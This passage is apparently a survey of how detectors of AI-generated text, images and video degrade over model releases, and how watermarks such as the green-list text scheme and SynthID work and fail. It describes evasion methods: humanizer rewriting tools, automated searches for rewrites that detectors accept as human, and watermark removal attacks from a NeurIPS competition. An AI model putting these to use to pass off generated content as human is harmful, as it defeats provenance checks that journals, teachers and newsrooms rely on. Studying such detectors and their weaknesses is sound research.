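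The collapses persisted under several changes to the experiment. Raising the false positive rate to 5% increased the detection rate to 57.9% for GPT-5 but only 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. A much cruder detector that only compares word frequencies also collapsed at the same two models. So did detectors trained on rewrites from two other prompts, although the results with those prompts also showed a limit to the encouraging results in the first row. With about 400 training abstracts, fully up-to-date detectors caught a median of 97.3% of the two-step rewrites, but only 75.9% when the prompt asked the model to improve clarity and coherence. Near-perfect detection after retraining seems to require a thorough rewrite and many training examples.

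The two collapses show that a detector can pass every check for two years and then fail within a day, without anyone attacking it. However, two collapses in 20 releases are weak evidence for a failure rate.

### Vocabulary as an early warning

Nakajima and Mizuno looked for a property of the models that would explain where detection carried over and where it broke down, and found a good candidate in word choice. For each model they counted how often every word appeared in its rewrites. They then measured how far apart two models' word frequencies were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two sets of rewrites and M(w) is their average, the divergence is:

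JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

A word adds nothing to the total if both models use it equally often, and half its frequency if only one of them uses it. The total is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no words in common.

Across all 253 pairs of models, the rank correlation between this distance and the detection rate was −0.85 (−1 would mean that detection always fell as distance rose). The correlation was still −0.79 after Nakajima and Mizuno adjusted for the time between releases, so time explains little of it. Models from different companies can even be closer to each other than models from the same one. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, released at about the same time. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the vocabularies furthest from any predecessor's.

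This distance is useful because anyone can measure it on the day of a release. Measuring it requires only a word count on a sample of the new model's rewrites, with no training and no information from the company about how it built the model. But the correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary causes the failures, and a ranking doesn't provide a cut-off above which an engineer should take the detector out of service. Nakajima and Mizuno call the distance one candidate signal and want it tested on future releases.

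### The price of covering every model

An institution might try to avoid the problem by keeping rewrites from every model it can find. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this both by running all 23 detectors and flagging any text that at least one of them flagged, and by training a single detector on rewrites from all 23 models.

| Screen covering all 23 models | Human abstracts flagged | Median share of rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
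|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors, with one threshold for the whole screen | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One detector trained on the mixture | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

The first screen wrongly flags about one human abstract in eight. If the 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, made their mistakes independently, the screen would wrongly flag one in five (1 − 0.99²³ is 20.6%), so they share some of their errors but far from all. The share of human abstracts wrongly flagged grows with every model the institution adds. A stricter common threshold fixes the false positives, but the screen then misses one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

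The mixed detector misses a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though its training data included text from that model. This might have been because each model supplied only a small part of the training examples, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained the detector on every rewrite they had. That didn't help on average, with a miss rate of 37.9%, and the rate ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on which abstracts were in the training set.

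The same simulation suggests that the 3.8% figure for Muse-Glimmer is somewhat too pessimistic, because it comes from a detector trained only on text from Meta's models. A detector trained on all 22 earlier models from the three companies caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites before seeing any of them. That is still a bad failure, but a company with a broad collection of AI text would have missed fewer rewrites. For GPT-5, however, broader training made almost no difference (26.7% against 26.6%).

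### Commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors have far more training data than university laboratories do, and an audit by Jabarian and Imas found that this makes their detectors better. Jabarian and Imas, who report no financial ties to the companies, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each.

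With the best cut-off for each kind of text, Pangram missed at most 2% of any model's output. Originality.AI and GPTZero missed up to 4.5% and 7% respectively, mostly on short reviews. All three did far better than the open classifier from 2019, which still labeled about 90% of human passages as AI-written at a cut-off of 0.9.

The audit appeared as a working paper in September 2025. Its newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 had been out for a month.

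A year later, Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 400 of the rewritten abstracts from each of their 23 models. The results were almost the reverse of those for their own detectors. Pangram did best on GPT-5, missing 6.5% of its rewrites. The company had had about nine months to learn from GPT-5 before it released the tested version in May 2026. Pangram did worst on Muse-Glimmer, a model released after that version, and missed 79.8% of its rewrites. But miss rates had no significant trend with release date across the 23 models, so novelty can't be the whole explanation.

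Across all the models, Pangram missed about 32% of the rewrites. It missed 45.2% in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Pangram recognised AI involvement in only 34% of the abstracts GPT-5.4 wrote, though it was almost perfect on older models. Detection improved a lot with the version Pangram released in May, but for about two months customers were paying for a detector that missed most abstracts by one of the leading models.

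During those same months, Pangram reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues don't know why the figures differ so much, but suggest that the length of the texts or an unfamiliar prompt may explain it. Both figures may well be accurate, so a journal will have to test a detector on abstracts to know how well it works on them.

### General models as detectors

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (1 December 2026) that an institution may not need a specialised detector. They gave leading general-purpose models one document and one prompt, without web access, examples or special training. The prompt asked the model to list its evidence and then judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose.

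On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts (0.01%), and Pangram flagged none, but most of the human texts were older. On 812 news articles published after the models' release, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Nobody could verify who wrote these articles, so some of the ones Gemini flagged may have been AI-written.

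Models have only recently become good at judging who wrote a document's prose. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a smaller sample of 860 documents. Accuracy on this task rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Among the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation between that score and detection accuracy was 0.94. For this correlation, a document counted as correct only if the model was right about both the prose and the ideas, which is more than a journal's detector usually has to do.

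If the trend continues, forecasts will need to account for two effects of a new model release. The release can break a trained classifier, but the new model can also be a better detector, which people can switch to without collecting labelled examples. This approach is also cheap. At standard prices, Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

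The models could have seen these public datasets in training, so Desai and colleagues also tested them on 200 stories that were too new to have been in the training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction, which suggests that memorisation wasn't a major factor. The test is less informative about how today's models would perform on AI writing from 2028.

The results also bear on whether human and AI text are becoming too alike to tell apart. Applying the inequality behind the AUROC bound to Gemini's figures gives a total variation distance of about 0.97 or more for the fully AI-written texts in this collection. Applying it to the results from Nakajima and Mizuno's up-to-date detectors gives at least 0.96 for each of their 23 models.

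### Rewritten text and fully AI text

These findings seem to conflict with Pangram missing a third of the rewritten abstracts, partly because Desai and colleagues' headline figure excludes rewritten text. Their collection also included 8,539 documents in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. The three best general models in the full test missed between 1% and 3% of fully AI-written texts, but 17% to 19% of these mixed documents. Some of the misses are understandable, because in the lightest edits from one dataset the writing model had changed a median of only 2% of the words.

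Detection seems to depend at least as much on which model did the rewriting, and how recently the detector's makers had studied that model, as on the type of text. Jabarian and Imas also asked their models to reword human passages without changing the substance, and Pangram missed almost none of the results. Desai and colleagues even count texts from Jabarian and Imas's study as fully AI. When Ren and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rewrite scientific abstracts, Pangram caught 96% of them, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 on the same kind of document and much the same task.

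The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but nobody has compared them directly by giving Nakajima and Mizuno's Muse-Glimmer rewrites to both the general models and the newer Pangram. The general models might do worse on them than expected, because all the original abstracts are from 2018 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text from before the age of language models as proof that a human wrote it. When it did this with a text that AI had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 80.3% in general. However, changing the years in 190 documents to 2026 altered almost none of its verdicts, so it may have used the dates more to justify its verdicts than to reach them.

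Desai and colleagues also did not score Pangram on the texts with human ideas and AI prose, because Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, while their datasets count any editing at all. This is a fair reason, but the exclusion leaves out the case where Nakajima and Mizuno had found many misses. Coauthor Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, and another coauthor works at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The missing comparison is a better reason for caution than these affiliations, since the main finding, that cheaper products are as good, does little to promote Pangram.

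Documents that are part human and part AI are even harder to detect, and until recently there was little data to train detectors on them. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) provides such data in English and Russian. It includes about 590,000 texts for ordinary classification, with AI texts from 38 models. Another 79,342 texts have every AI-written passage marked to the exact character, and 27,700 of those mix human and AI writing. Some of the mixed texts were made by models filling gaps in human writing, and others by people editing AI drafts by hand.

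On one statistical measure of a text's complexity, English texts of mixed human and AI authorship differed from human ones by 0.0017, while fully AI texts differed by 0.0233. A detector that relied on this measure would have very little to distinguish the mixed texts from human ones. Larger collections of text should help with mixed authorship, but they still go out of date. After another vocabulary shift like GPT-5's, Tolstykh and colleagues would need to add the new model's text to their collection.

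### Paraphrasing tools

Some companies sell "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran all the AI-written texts in their study through one of them, StealthGPT, on its default setting. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the texts in most categories. Originality.AI missed around 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the long texts, and its detection rate fell only slightly on short ones.

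StealthGPT is a general tool, however, and nobody in the test was trying to evade Pangram in particular. Ren and colleagues did try to evade specific detectors, using an automated search for rewrites that kept the content but that the detector would accept as human. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. They also mention an earlier experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which Pangram caught only 3% of the text produced by models trained to imitate a particular author. Success against a commercial humanizer is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work against a determined opponent.

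Retraining the detector on evasive text gave limited protection in a test by Ren and colleagues. In each of three rounds, the detector learned from all the evasive text of earlier rounds, and the attacker then tried again. The attacker needed more attempts each round but kept succeeding, and in the last round the retrained detector caught 49.2% of the AI text.

One proposed remedy is to let the detector learn from the unlabelled texts it has to judge. AI texts tend to resemble one another, even when reworded to evade detection, so in a large enough batch they form a recognisable group. In the last round, this method caught 99% of the AI text. Its average accuracy across human and AI text was 94.4%, which implies a false positive rate of about 10%. That is about ten times what most journals would accept, although the test used single sentences, and whole documents should be easier. Because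 the method needs a large batch, it suits a conference with thousands of submissions but not a teacher with one suspicious essay.

### Drift in human writing

Detectors learn what human writing looks like from text that people wrote before ChatGPT. As people's writing changes and becomes less like those examples, a detector may start to mistake it for AI-written text.

Verified human writing from recent years is scarce, so Ren and colleagues measured this effect on an earlier decade. They imagined that language models had spread in 2010, trained detectors with human abstracts from that year, and tested them on abstracts from 2010 to 2020. One widely used method uses word frequencies to estimate the share of sentences in a collection that AI wrote. Its estimate rose from 2.3% for the 2010 abstracts to 15.1% for the 2020 abstracts, although the true share in both years was practically zero.

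A detector that judged sentences one at a time degraded in the same way. It mislabelled 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written and 26.6% of those from 2020. Both false positive rates are far too high for practical use, because these were small detectors working on single sentences without a strict threshold. The abstracts came from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. Its mix of subjects changed a good deal over the decade, so some of the drift may reflect new topics rather than new writing habits, though a detector would make the mistakes either way.

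This weakens the check that a university can run on a detector using essays from before ChatGPT. If students now write differently from the students of 2019, the detector could have a false positive rate of 1% on the old essays but a much higher rate on current students' writing.

Some evidence suggests that commercial detectors have remained reliable so far. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from 2020 and used them to estimate the amount of AI writing in abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary detectors found an increase more than three times as large as the method that learns from the batch did. The estimate from Pangram, a commercial detector, was close to the lower figure, which Ren and colleagues think is more accurate.

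Keeping that up will get more expensive. Developers can generate text from a new AI model in an afternoon, but they can't safely collect human text from today's internet, since much of what they find may be AI-written. People who read a lot of AI prose may also pick up its phrases. The only solution Ren and colleagues know of is to pay people to write under conditions that rule out AI, but paid writing may differ slightly from the writing the detector has to classify.

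## How detectors of synthetic images and video have degraded

Like text detectors, image and video detectors have to deal with new AI models replacing old ones. Apps also compress, shrink and crop pictures before anyone checks them, which removes some of the evidence, a problem text detectors mostly avoid. The published record goes back to 2018, which is long enough to see several kinds of detector degrade.

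### What the detectors pick up

The first detectors of deepfakes (AI-made pictures or videos that imitate a real person) looked for a single visible mistake, such as eyes that never blink. Detectors like that are easy to understand, so the people who write the generating software can tell which mistake to fix.

Other detectors look for a fingerprint, a statistical trace that a generator's design leaves in the pixels. Many generators produce a small or compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, and the enlarging leaves regular patterns. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana, Diko and colleagues, 2025) notes that GANs, an older family of image generators, typically left a grid-like pattern. Diffusion models, a newer family that turns random noise into a picture step by step, often don't. Because a fingerprint, unlike a watermark, is unintentional, a design change can remove it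 by accident.

BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, evaluated its own image detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. The detector had an AUROC of at least 0.999 on 18 of 21 generators but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which produces pixels directly instead of enlarging a compressed version. The company suspects that its detector relies partly on traces of the enlarging step. It acknowledges that the pattern is inconsistent, since the detector had no trouble with Google's Imagen 3, which comes from a line of generators that also work directly in pixels.

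Most current detectors learn their own features from labelled examples, often starting from a large general-purpose vision network. Their makers therefore know much less about which features a detector uses, and it can fail unexpectedly on some kinds of fake. BitMind's image detector averages the outputs of four networks. On a well-known set of face swaps, one of them scored an AUROC of 0.211, far worse than guessing, while two others scored 0.95. The combined detector scored above 0.85 on each of the 31 kinds of fake the company tested.

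### How long a visible cue lasts

Blinking is the best-known example of a cue that stopped working. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) pointed out that face-swapping software learned from photographs, and that people rarely post ones in which their eyes are closed. The fakes therefore hardly blinked, whereas an adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute.

Li and colleagues built a program to detect blinks and reported an AUROC of 0.99. That figure measures how well the program told open eyes from closed ones in ten test videos, not how well it told fakes from real footage. A lack of blinks is also an unreliable sign of a fake, because people blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading, as a politician with a teleprompter does. If blinks came at random at that rate, about one genuine 30-second clip in ten would contain none.

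In a 2018 article for general readers, Lyu gave a detection rate above 95% and explained that forgers could beat the method by training on images of closed eyes or on video. Around the same time, Deseret News reported that many of the available programs still didn't reproduce blinking well. In June 2019, Lyu wrote in *'Deepfakes' Are Videos Designed to Trick You Into Thinking They're Real* (TIME, 2019) that the latest deepfakes had adapted. Blinking therefore stopped being a reliable cue within about a year of the method's publication, though June 2019 is only when Lyu reported the change. A forecaster would want to know what share of fakes blinked each month, but nobody seems to have counted.

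The pulse was a subtler cue and stayed useful for longer. Blood flow changes skin colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a program can measure this from ordinary video. Li and colleagues suggested in 2018 that fakes might lack a pulse. Peter Eisert and colleagues at the Humboldt University of Berlin tested the idea on recent face swaps, as Frontiers reports in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask* (2025). Their program needed ten seconds of video and came within two or three beats a minute of a medical heart monitor, and it found a realistic pulse in the fakes too.

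The pulse in the fakes came from the real video that supplied the facial movements, because the small changes in skin tone were copied along with the movements. A detection cue can therefore stop working as a side effect of better copying, even if no forger knows about it. Eisert's team proposes looking next at how blood flow varies across the face, which current fakes don't reproduce realistically.

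Hands were another popular cue for detecting deepfakes. In the University at Buffalo notice *Siwei Lyu quoted about new deepfake detector*, Lyu said that no deepfake program had yet produced realistic human hands. *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (Lyu, January 2026) reports that faces, voices and full-body performances had improved far beyond what many experts had expected. That isn't a test of hands in particular, but it suggests they would now be a poor cue for a new detector.

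### Laboratory scores and real-world scores

Detectors that rely on learned features have done much worse on unfamiliar material than on the kind they trained on, even when both were made at about the same time. This has happened even though learned features should be harder to remove than one visible mistake.

More than 2,000 people took part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes from Facebook and several partners. The best entry scored about 83% on the public test videos. On a hidden set that included footage from the internet, the winner scored about 65%, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The detectors were only months old, so ageing can't explain much of the gap.

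Old fakes become easier to catch over time. In 2026, BitMind's face-video detector had an AUROC of 0.947 on about 1,000 videos from the Challenge's collection, without having trained on that collection. Good results on an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch today's fakes.

Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 45% to 50% lower on it than on academic benchmarks. The best open-source detector had an AUROC of 0.56 on images and 0.63 on videos, where 0.5 is chance. The best commercial product had 0.90 on images and 0.79 on videos, but no commercial product reached 90% accuracy.

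Some of the gap comes from changes made to a file after it is created. On a separate set of face swaps, shrinking the images to 128 pixels lowered one older detector's AUROC from 0.857 to 0.361 and that of BitMind's own detector from 0.936 to 0.799. The fakes came from the same generators throughout, so a newsroom's detector could become much less accurate on pictures shrunk by messaging apps, even if no new AI model appeared.

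Vendors rarely mention any of this in their advertising. *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), from the Columbia Journalism Review, contrasts one vendor's claim to have solved the problem with a study in which even the best models recognised AI content only about two-thirds of the time.

### Three years of images on X

To measure how detectors age, researchers need to test unchanged detectors on real-world images from different dates. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) come closest to this in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They used Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. From posts between 2023 and 2025, they took 10,866 images that the notes indicated were AI-generated and the same number of real photographs with misleading captions, matched by year.

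They then ran six detectors on all of them without any retraining. Three were specialised detectors of synthetic images. The others were general AI models that can look at pictures, which the researchers simply asked whether each image was AI or real. The paper gives exact detection rates for the start and end of the period for four of the six:

| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
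|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 35 | 47% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 29 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 20 | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 15 | 25% |

Chrysidis and colleagues describe the falls as "roughly 16% to 36%". These must be percentage points, because RINE's detection rate fell by 47% in relative terms. A reader who took the range as relative would think RINE still caught at least 48% of AI images at the end of 2025, but it caught 39%.

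False positive rates stayed roughly level, as one would expect if new generators change only the fakes, but they were high from the start. Over the whole period, RINE wrongly flagged 30.5% of real images, and GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest rate of the six detectors, wrongly flagged 15.1%. If one in ten of the pictures that reach a fact-checker is AI-generated, then at RINE's average false positive rate, about 21% of its flags would have been correct in early 2023. By late 2025 that would have fallen to 13%, barely above the 10% chance that a picture picked at random is AI-generated.

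The labels are the weakest part of the study. They came from keywords in the notes and from judgements by Gemma 3, which belongs to the same model family as one of the detectors tested. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels for images. That much error would lower all the detection rates a little, but it couldn't produce a fall of 35 points unless the labels had become far worse over time. Some note-writers also cited Grok's answers as evidence, which may have made Grok look more accurate than it is.

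Another bias probably makes the detectors look better than they are. A fake could enter the collection only if somebody on X had recognised it, so the most convincing ones are missing. However, the general models may have seen some of the 2023 images during training, which would exaggerate their decline.

The study also can't show how much of the fall comes from newer generators and how much from changes in what people post. AI-GenBench, a benchmark that orders generators by release date, addresses that question more directly. Still, both specialised detectors in the table lost at least 29 points in under three years, and the study is probably the best measurement so far of how frozen image detectors perform on images people actually shared.

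### Fakes from generators that don't exist yet

Fontana and colleagues make the much stronger claim that training a detector on current fakes barely helps it detect future ones, because every generator leaves its own signature and these signatures don't carry over to other generators.

They put six collections of real and fake media in order of release, from July 2018 to February 2024, and simulated a detector that receives new examples every month. They tried four small neural networks and eight ways of updating them, with various settings, for 618 configurations in all. Their measure of foresight, forward transfer, is the detector's average AUROC on every collection that has not yet come out. If C(t) is the detector at time t and D(i) is the i-th collection:

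forward transfer at t = average of AUROC(C(t) on D(i)) over all i > t

Average forward transfer was between 0.47 and 0.57 for every network and method, so the detectors performed close to chance. The best AUROC for any configuration on the next collection was 0.594, or 0.094 above chance. With each further step, the advantage over chance shrank on average to 0.54 of its previous size. At that rate, the best AUROC would fall to about 0.515 after three further steps (0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³).

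This result is less certain than the number of simulations suggests, because all 618 configurations used the same six collections and so contain only five moves from one collection to the next. Those moves also changed far more than the generator. The earliest collection consists of low-resolution face-swap videos, while the last two contain everyday scenes and objects, and the images in the final one are only 32 pixels wide. A detector that had learned to examine faces would have struggled with the last two regardless of which software had made them.

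No configuration scored above 0.594 on the next collection at any step, including the last. The last two collections both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a popular open image generator, so something other than a new generator must have caused the failure at that step, probably the change in size and subject.

The networks were also weak. When Fontana and colleagues trained them on all six collections together, so that none of the test fakes came from an unfamiliar collection, the best network had an AUROC of 0.960 and the worst only 0.726. A network that can't reliably recognise the kinds of fakes it was trained on is a poor test of whether any detector could recognise new kinds.

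A narrower experiment produced a quite different result. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection showing people talking to webcams, one from 2024 and the other from April 2025. The versions have the same format but share no people and no exact generation method. A detector trained on the 2024 version had an AUROC of 0.997 on fakes from that version and 0.902 on fakes from the newer one.

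That is a serious loss, but the detector still did far better than guessing. The loss looked worse at the detector's usual threshold, where its detection rate fell from 98.7% to 64.2% while its false positive rate rose only from about 3% to 4%. It scored many fakes higher than real videos but below the threshold, so lowering the threshold could recover some of the loss.

Even here, the newer generators may not explain all of the decline. Richings and colleagues also reversed the test, training on the 2025 version and testing on the 2024 one. The detector caught 97.8% of the older fakes but wrongly flagged about 24% of the real videos. Better generators can't make real videos look fake, so the real videos in the two versions must differ too.

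Training on a wide range of generators seems to help detectors a good deal. The Community Forensics project collected images from thousands of generators that hobbyists and researchers had published. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that a detector trained on these images was right 89.2% of the time on a test of unfamiliar generators. Two well-known older detectors, each trained on the output of a single GAN, were right 51.3% and 54.0% of the time on the same test. The detectors also differed in design, so variety may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is hard to explain unless some of what a detector learns carries over to unfamiliar generators.

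The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim by Fontana and colleagues. A small, narrowly trained detector may be useless as soon as the material changes, while a broadly trained one loses accuracy on new generators, sometimes a lot, and someone has to measure how much.

### What retraining recovers

BitMind tries to keep its detector continually up to date by drawing on an open competition. Some participants earn rewards for producing fakes that fool the current detectors, and others for submitting better detectors. New generators can enter the competition within hours of their release. From time to time, BitMind trains the winning design further and releases it as a dated version, which stays fixed but is soon followed by another.

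In July 2026 the company published a comparison of three successive versions of its detector on fixed sets of recent media. The November 2025 version had not been trained on output from any of the generators in the test. On images, its AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April 2026 version. On video, including clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, the three versions scored 0.864, 0.904 and 0.936.

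Here are the experiments side by side:

| Test | AUROC on unseen generators | AUROC after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues, six collections | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| Richings and colleagues, webcam deepfakes | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| BitMind, images | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| BitMind, video | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Retraining closed about 38% of the gap to a perfect score on BitMind's images and 53% on its videos. Richings and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but they trained and tested on the same collection, an advantage that a company checking content from the open internet doesn't have.

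The later BitMind versions had trained on media from the same generators as the test, though not on the test items themselves. So the comparison measures how well the company restores a detector's accuracy after new generators appear, and is only weak evidence of how the April version would do on the generators of 2027. The detector's design may also have changed between versions, so the new training data might not explain all of the improvement.

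In a second test, the company ran the April versions of its detectors on newer material, 16,068 images and 17,039 videos that participants had made in late June and early July. The detectors flagged 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos, with little change over the three weeks. These results are encouraging, but the test included no real media, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The 92.3% is hard to interpret without a false positive rate from the same material.

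These are a vendor's results for its own product. Outsiders could check much of this, because BitMind has published its testing software and says that customers can use the exact version of the detector it tested. BitMind also reports some unflattering numbers and acknowledges that an independent audit of public detection tools, including its own, found that they missed many fakes.

Frequent retraining seems to take little computing power. In simulations by Fontana and colleagues, the best small network needed under seven minutes on one graphics card for more than six years of monthly updates, and ended with an AUROC of 0.932. Training it once on all the data took about 74 hours and gave an AUROC of 0.960. Finding new fakes soon enough and labelling them correctly is harder, and BitMind pays the participants in its competition to do this.

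Frequent retraining has not made video detection dependable. The April 2026 versions of BitMind's detectors caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 when set to wrongly flag 1% of real items. Those fakes were about two years old by then. A newsroom that checked 1,000 such videos, 100 of them fake, would catch 24 fakes, miss 76 and wrongly flag nine real videos.

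## How watermarks fail

A new image generator can make a classifier much less accurate, but a watermark still works if the company adds the same signal to the new model's output. Watermarks therefore suffer much less from drift than other detectors do. They fail when someone removes the mark, forges it onto real content or learns the secret behind it, and they don't help with content that never carried a mark.

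### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method that researchers were still testing in 2026. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, the watermarking program takes these steps:

1. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number.
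2. It uses that number to split the model's whole vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share γ of the tokens.
3. It adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. The model then picks its next token in the usual way.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4 (e²), which raises a 50% chance to 88%. When only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost makes almost no difference, so the text still reads normally.

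The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the two lists for each token and counts how many tokens are green. In a text written without the key, the expected share of green tokens is γ. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. With a threshold of 4, the detector should wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. Here is the calculation for a short and a long text, with γ = 0.5 and 80% green tokens in both:

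| Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 2.7 | No |
| 200 | 100 | 160 | 8.5 | Yes |

For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the text's length. A text with 80% green tokens must be 45 tokens long to reach the threshold. If editing lowers the share to 60%, the text must be about 400 tokens long.

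The long text in the table resembles those in a real test, in which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model write 200-token passages. These contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. The passages it missed were mainly ones where the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reciting memorised text. A smaller green list makes each green token stronger evidence. With γ = 0.25, a passage of only 36 tokens contained 28 green tokens, compared with the nine expected by chance, which gives a z of about 7.3.

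In practice, false positives are more common than three in 100,000. If a person repeats a phrase whose second word happens to be green, the detector counts it every time, unless its makers follow Kirchenbauer and colleagues' advice to count each phrase once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives than theory predicts.

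### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID, Google DeepMind's image watermark, uses one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it. The networks learn the pattern during training, so no engineer has to design it. Gowal and colleagues trained them on pictures edited in many ways, such as by cropping and compression, and penalised both detection errors and visible changes caused by the watermark.

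The encoder works on finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any generator, including other companies'. The version Google offers to partners can also hide 136 bits of information in a 512-by-512-pixel picture, enough to record whose product made it. A stronger mark would survive more editing but would be easier to see.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, each at its most severe setting. It detected 99.72% of the marks at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the best rival detected 83.37%. These are Google's own figures, and the test did not include deliberate attacks.

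Google can update the decoder at any time, but the decoder has to keep recognising the marks of every encoder Google has released, because Google can't change the marks in pictures that people have already shared. A weakness in an old encoder can therefore last as long as the pictures it marked circulate.

### Removing the mark

The theorem that strong watermarks are impossible doesn't show how much effort removal takes, so researchers have to measure it. In 2024 the AI conference NeurIPS hosted a competition, Erasing the Invisible, in which teams tried to remove hidden marks from images without spoiling them. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. The prizes totalled only $7,000, according to the competition's website (Erasing the Invisible, 2024).

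*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team won both tracks of the competition. Each track had 300 marked images. In one, the teams knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used, and in the other they knew nothing about them. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector still found the mark in 3.7% of the winners' images when the methods were known and 4.3% when they weren't. Keeping the method secret seems to have given very little protection, although the two tracks may not have used equally tough watermarks. The runners-up left 5.0% and 6.3% of the marks detectable, so the result didn't depend on one exceptional team. The winners' main training run against one of the known watermarks took less than two hours on a single graphics card.

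The competition also suggests that tests using only everyday edits can miss a watermark's weakness to deliberate attacks. Half the images in the first track carried a modified version of StegaStamp, an older research watermark. Gowal and colleagues found that the original StegaStamp survived every time, even under severe noise and loss of picture quality. After the winning attack, the detector could have found at most 11 of the 150 modified StegaStamp marks, or about 7%.

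In more recent results, how often a watermark is removed depends heavily on the attack. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one attack removed the mark from 2 of 186 images (1.1%) and another from 334 of 500 (66.8%). A company that tested its watermark only against the weaker attack would conclude that the mark was almost impossible to remove.

The same paper found that removing a watermark leaves traces, which a detector trained on a particular attack can recognise. A platform could treat these traces as suspicious, but they show only that someone ran the picture through a removal tool. A real photograph put through the same tool might well have them too.

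Better detectors can sometimes find a watermark that seemed to have been removed. *PGID* (2026) tested several research watermarks for diffusion models. After a removal attack, the standard detectors found almost none of the marks, but an improved detector found nearly all of them. Someone who shares a picture after trying to remove its watermark therefore can't be sure that future detectors will miss it. However, an attack designed against the improved detector might succeed.

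*MarkNull* (2026) reports that a simple attack on SynthID failed on all 20 test images and that stronger attacks succeeded. However, it tested for the watermark with the Gemini chatbot, whose SynthID checks have proved inconsistent.

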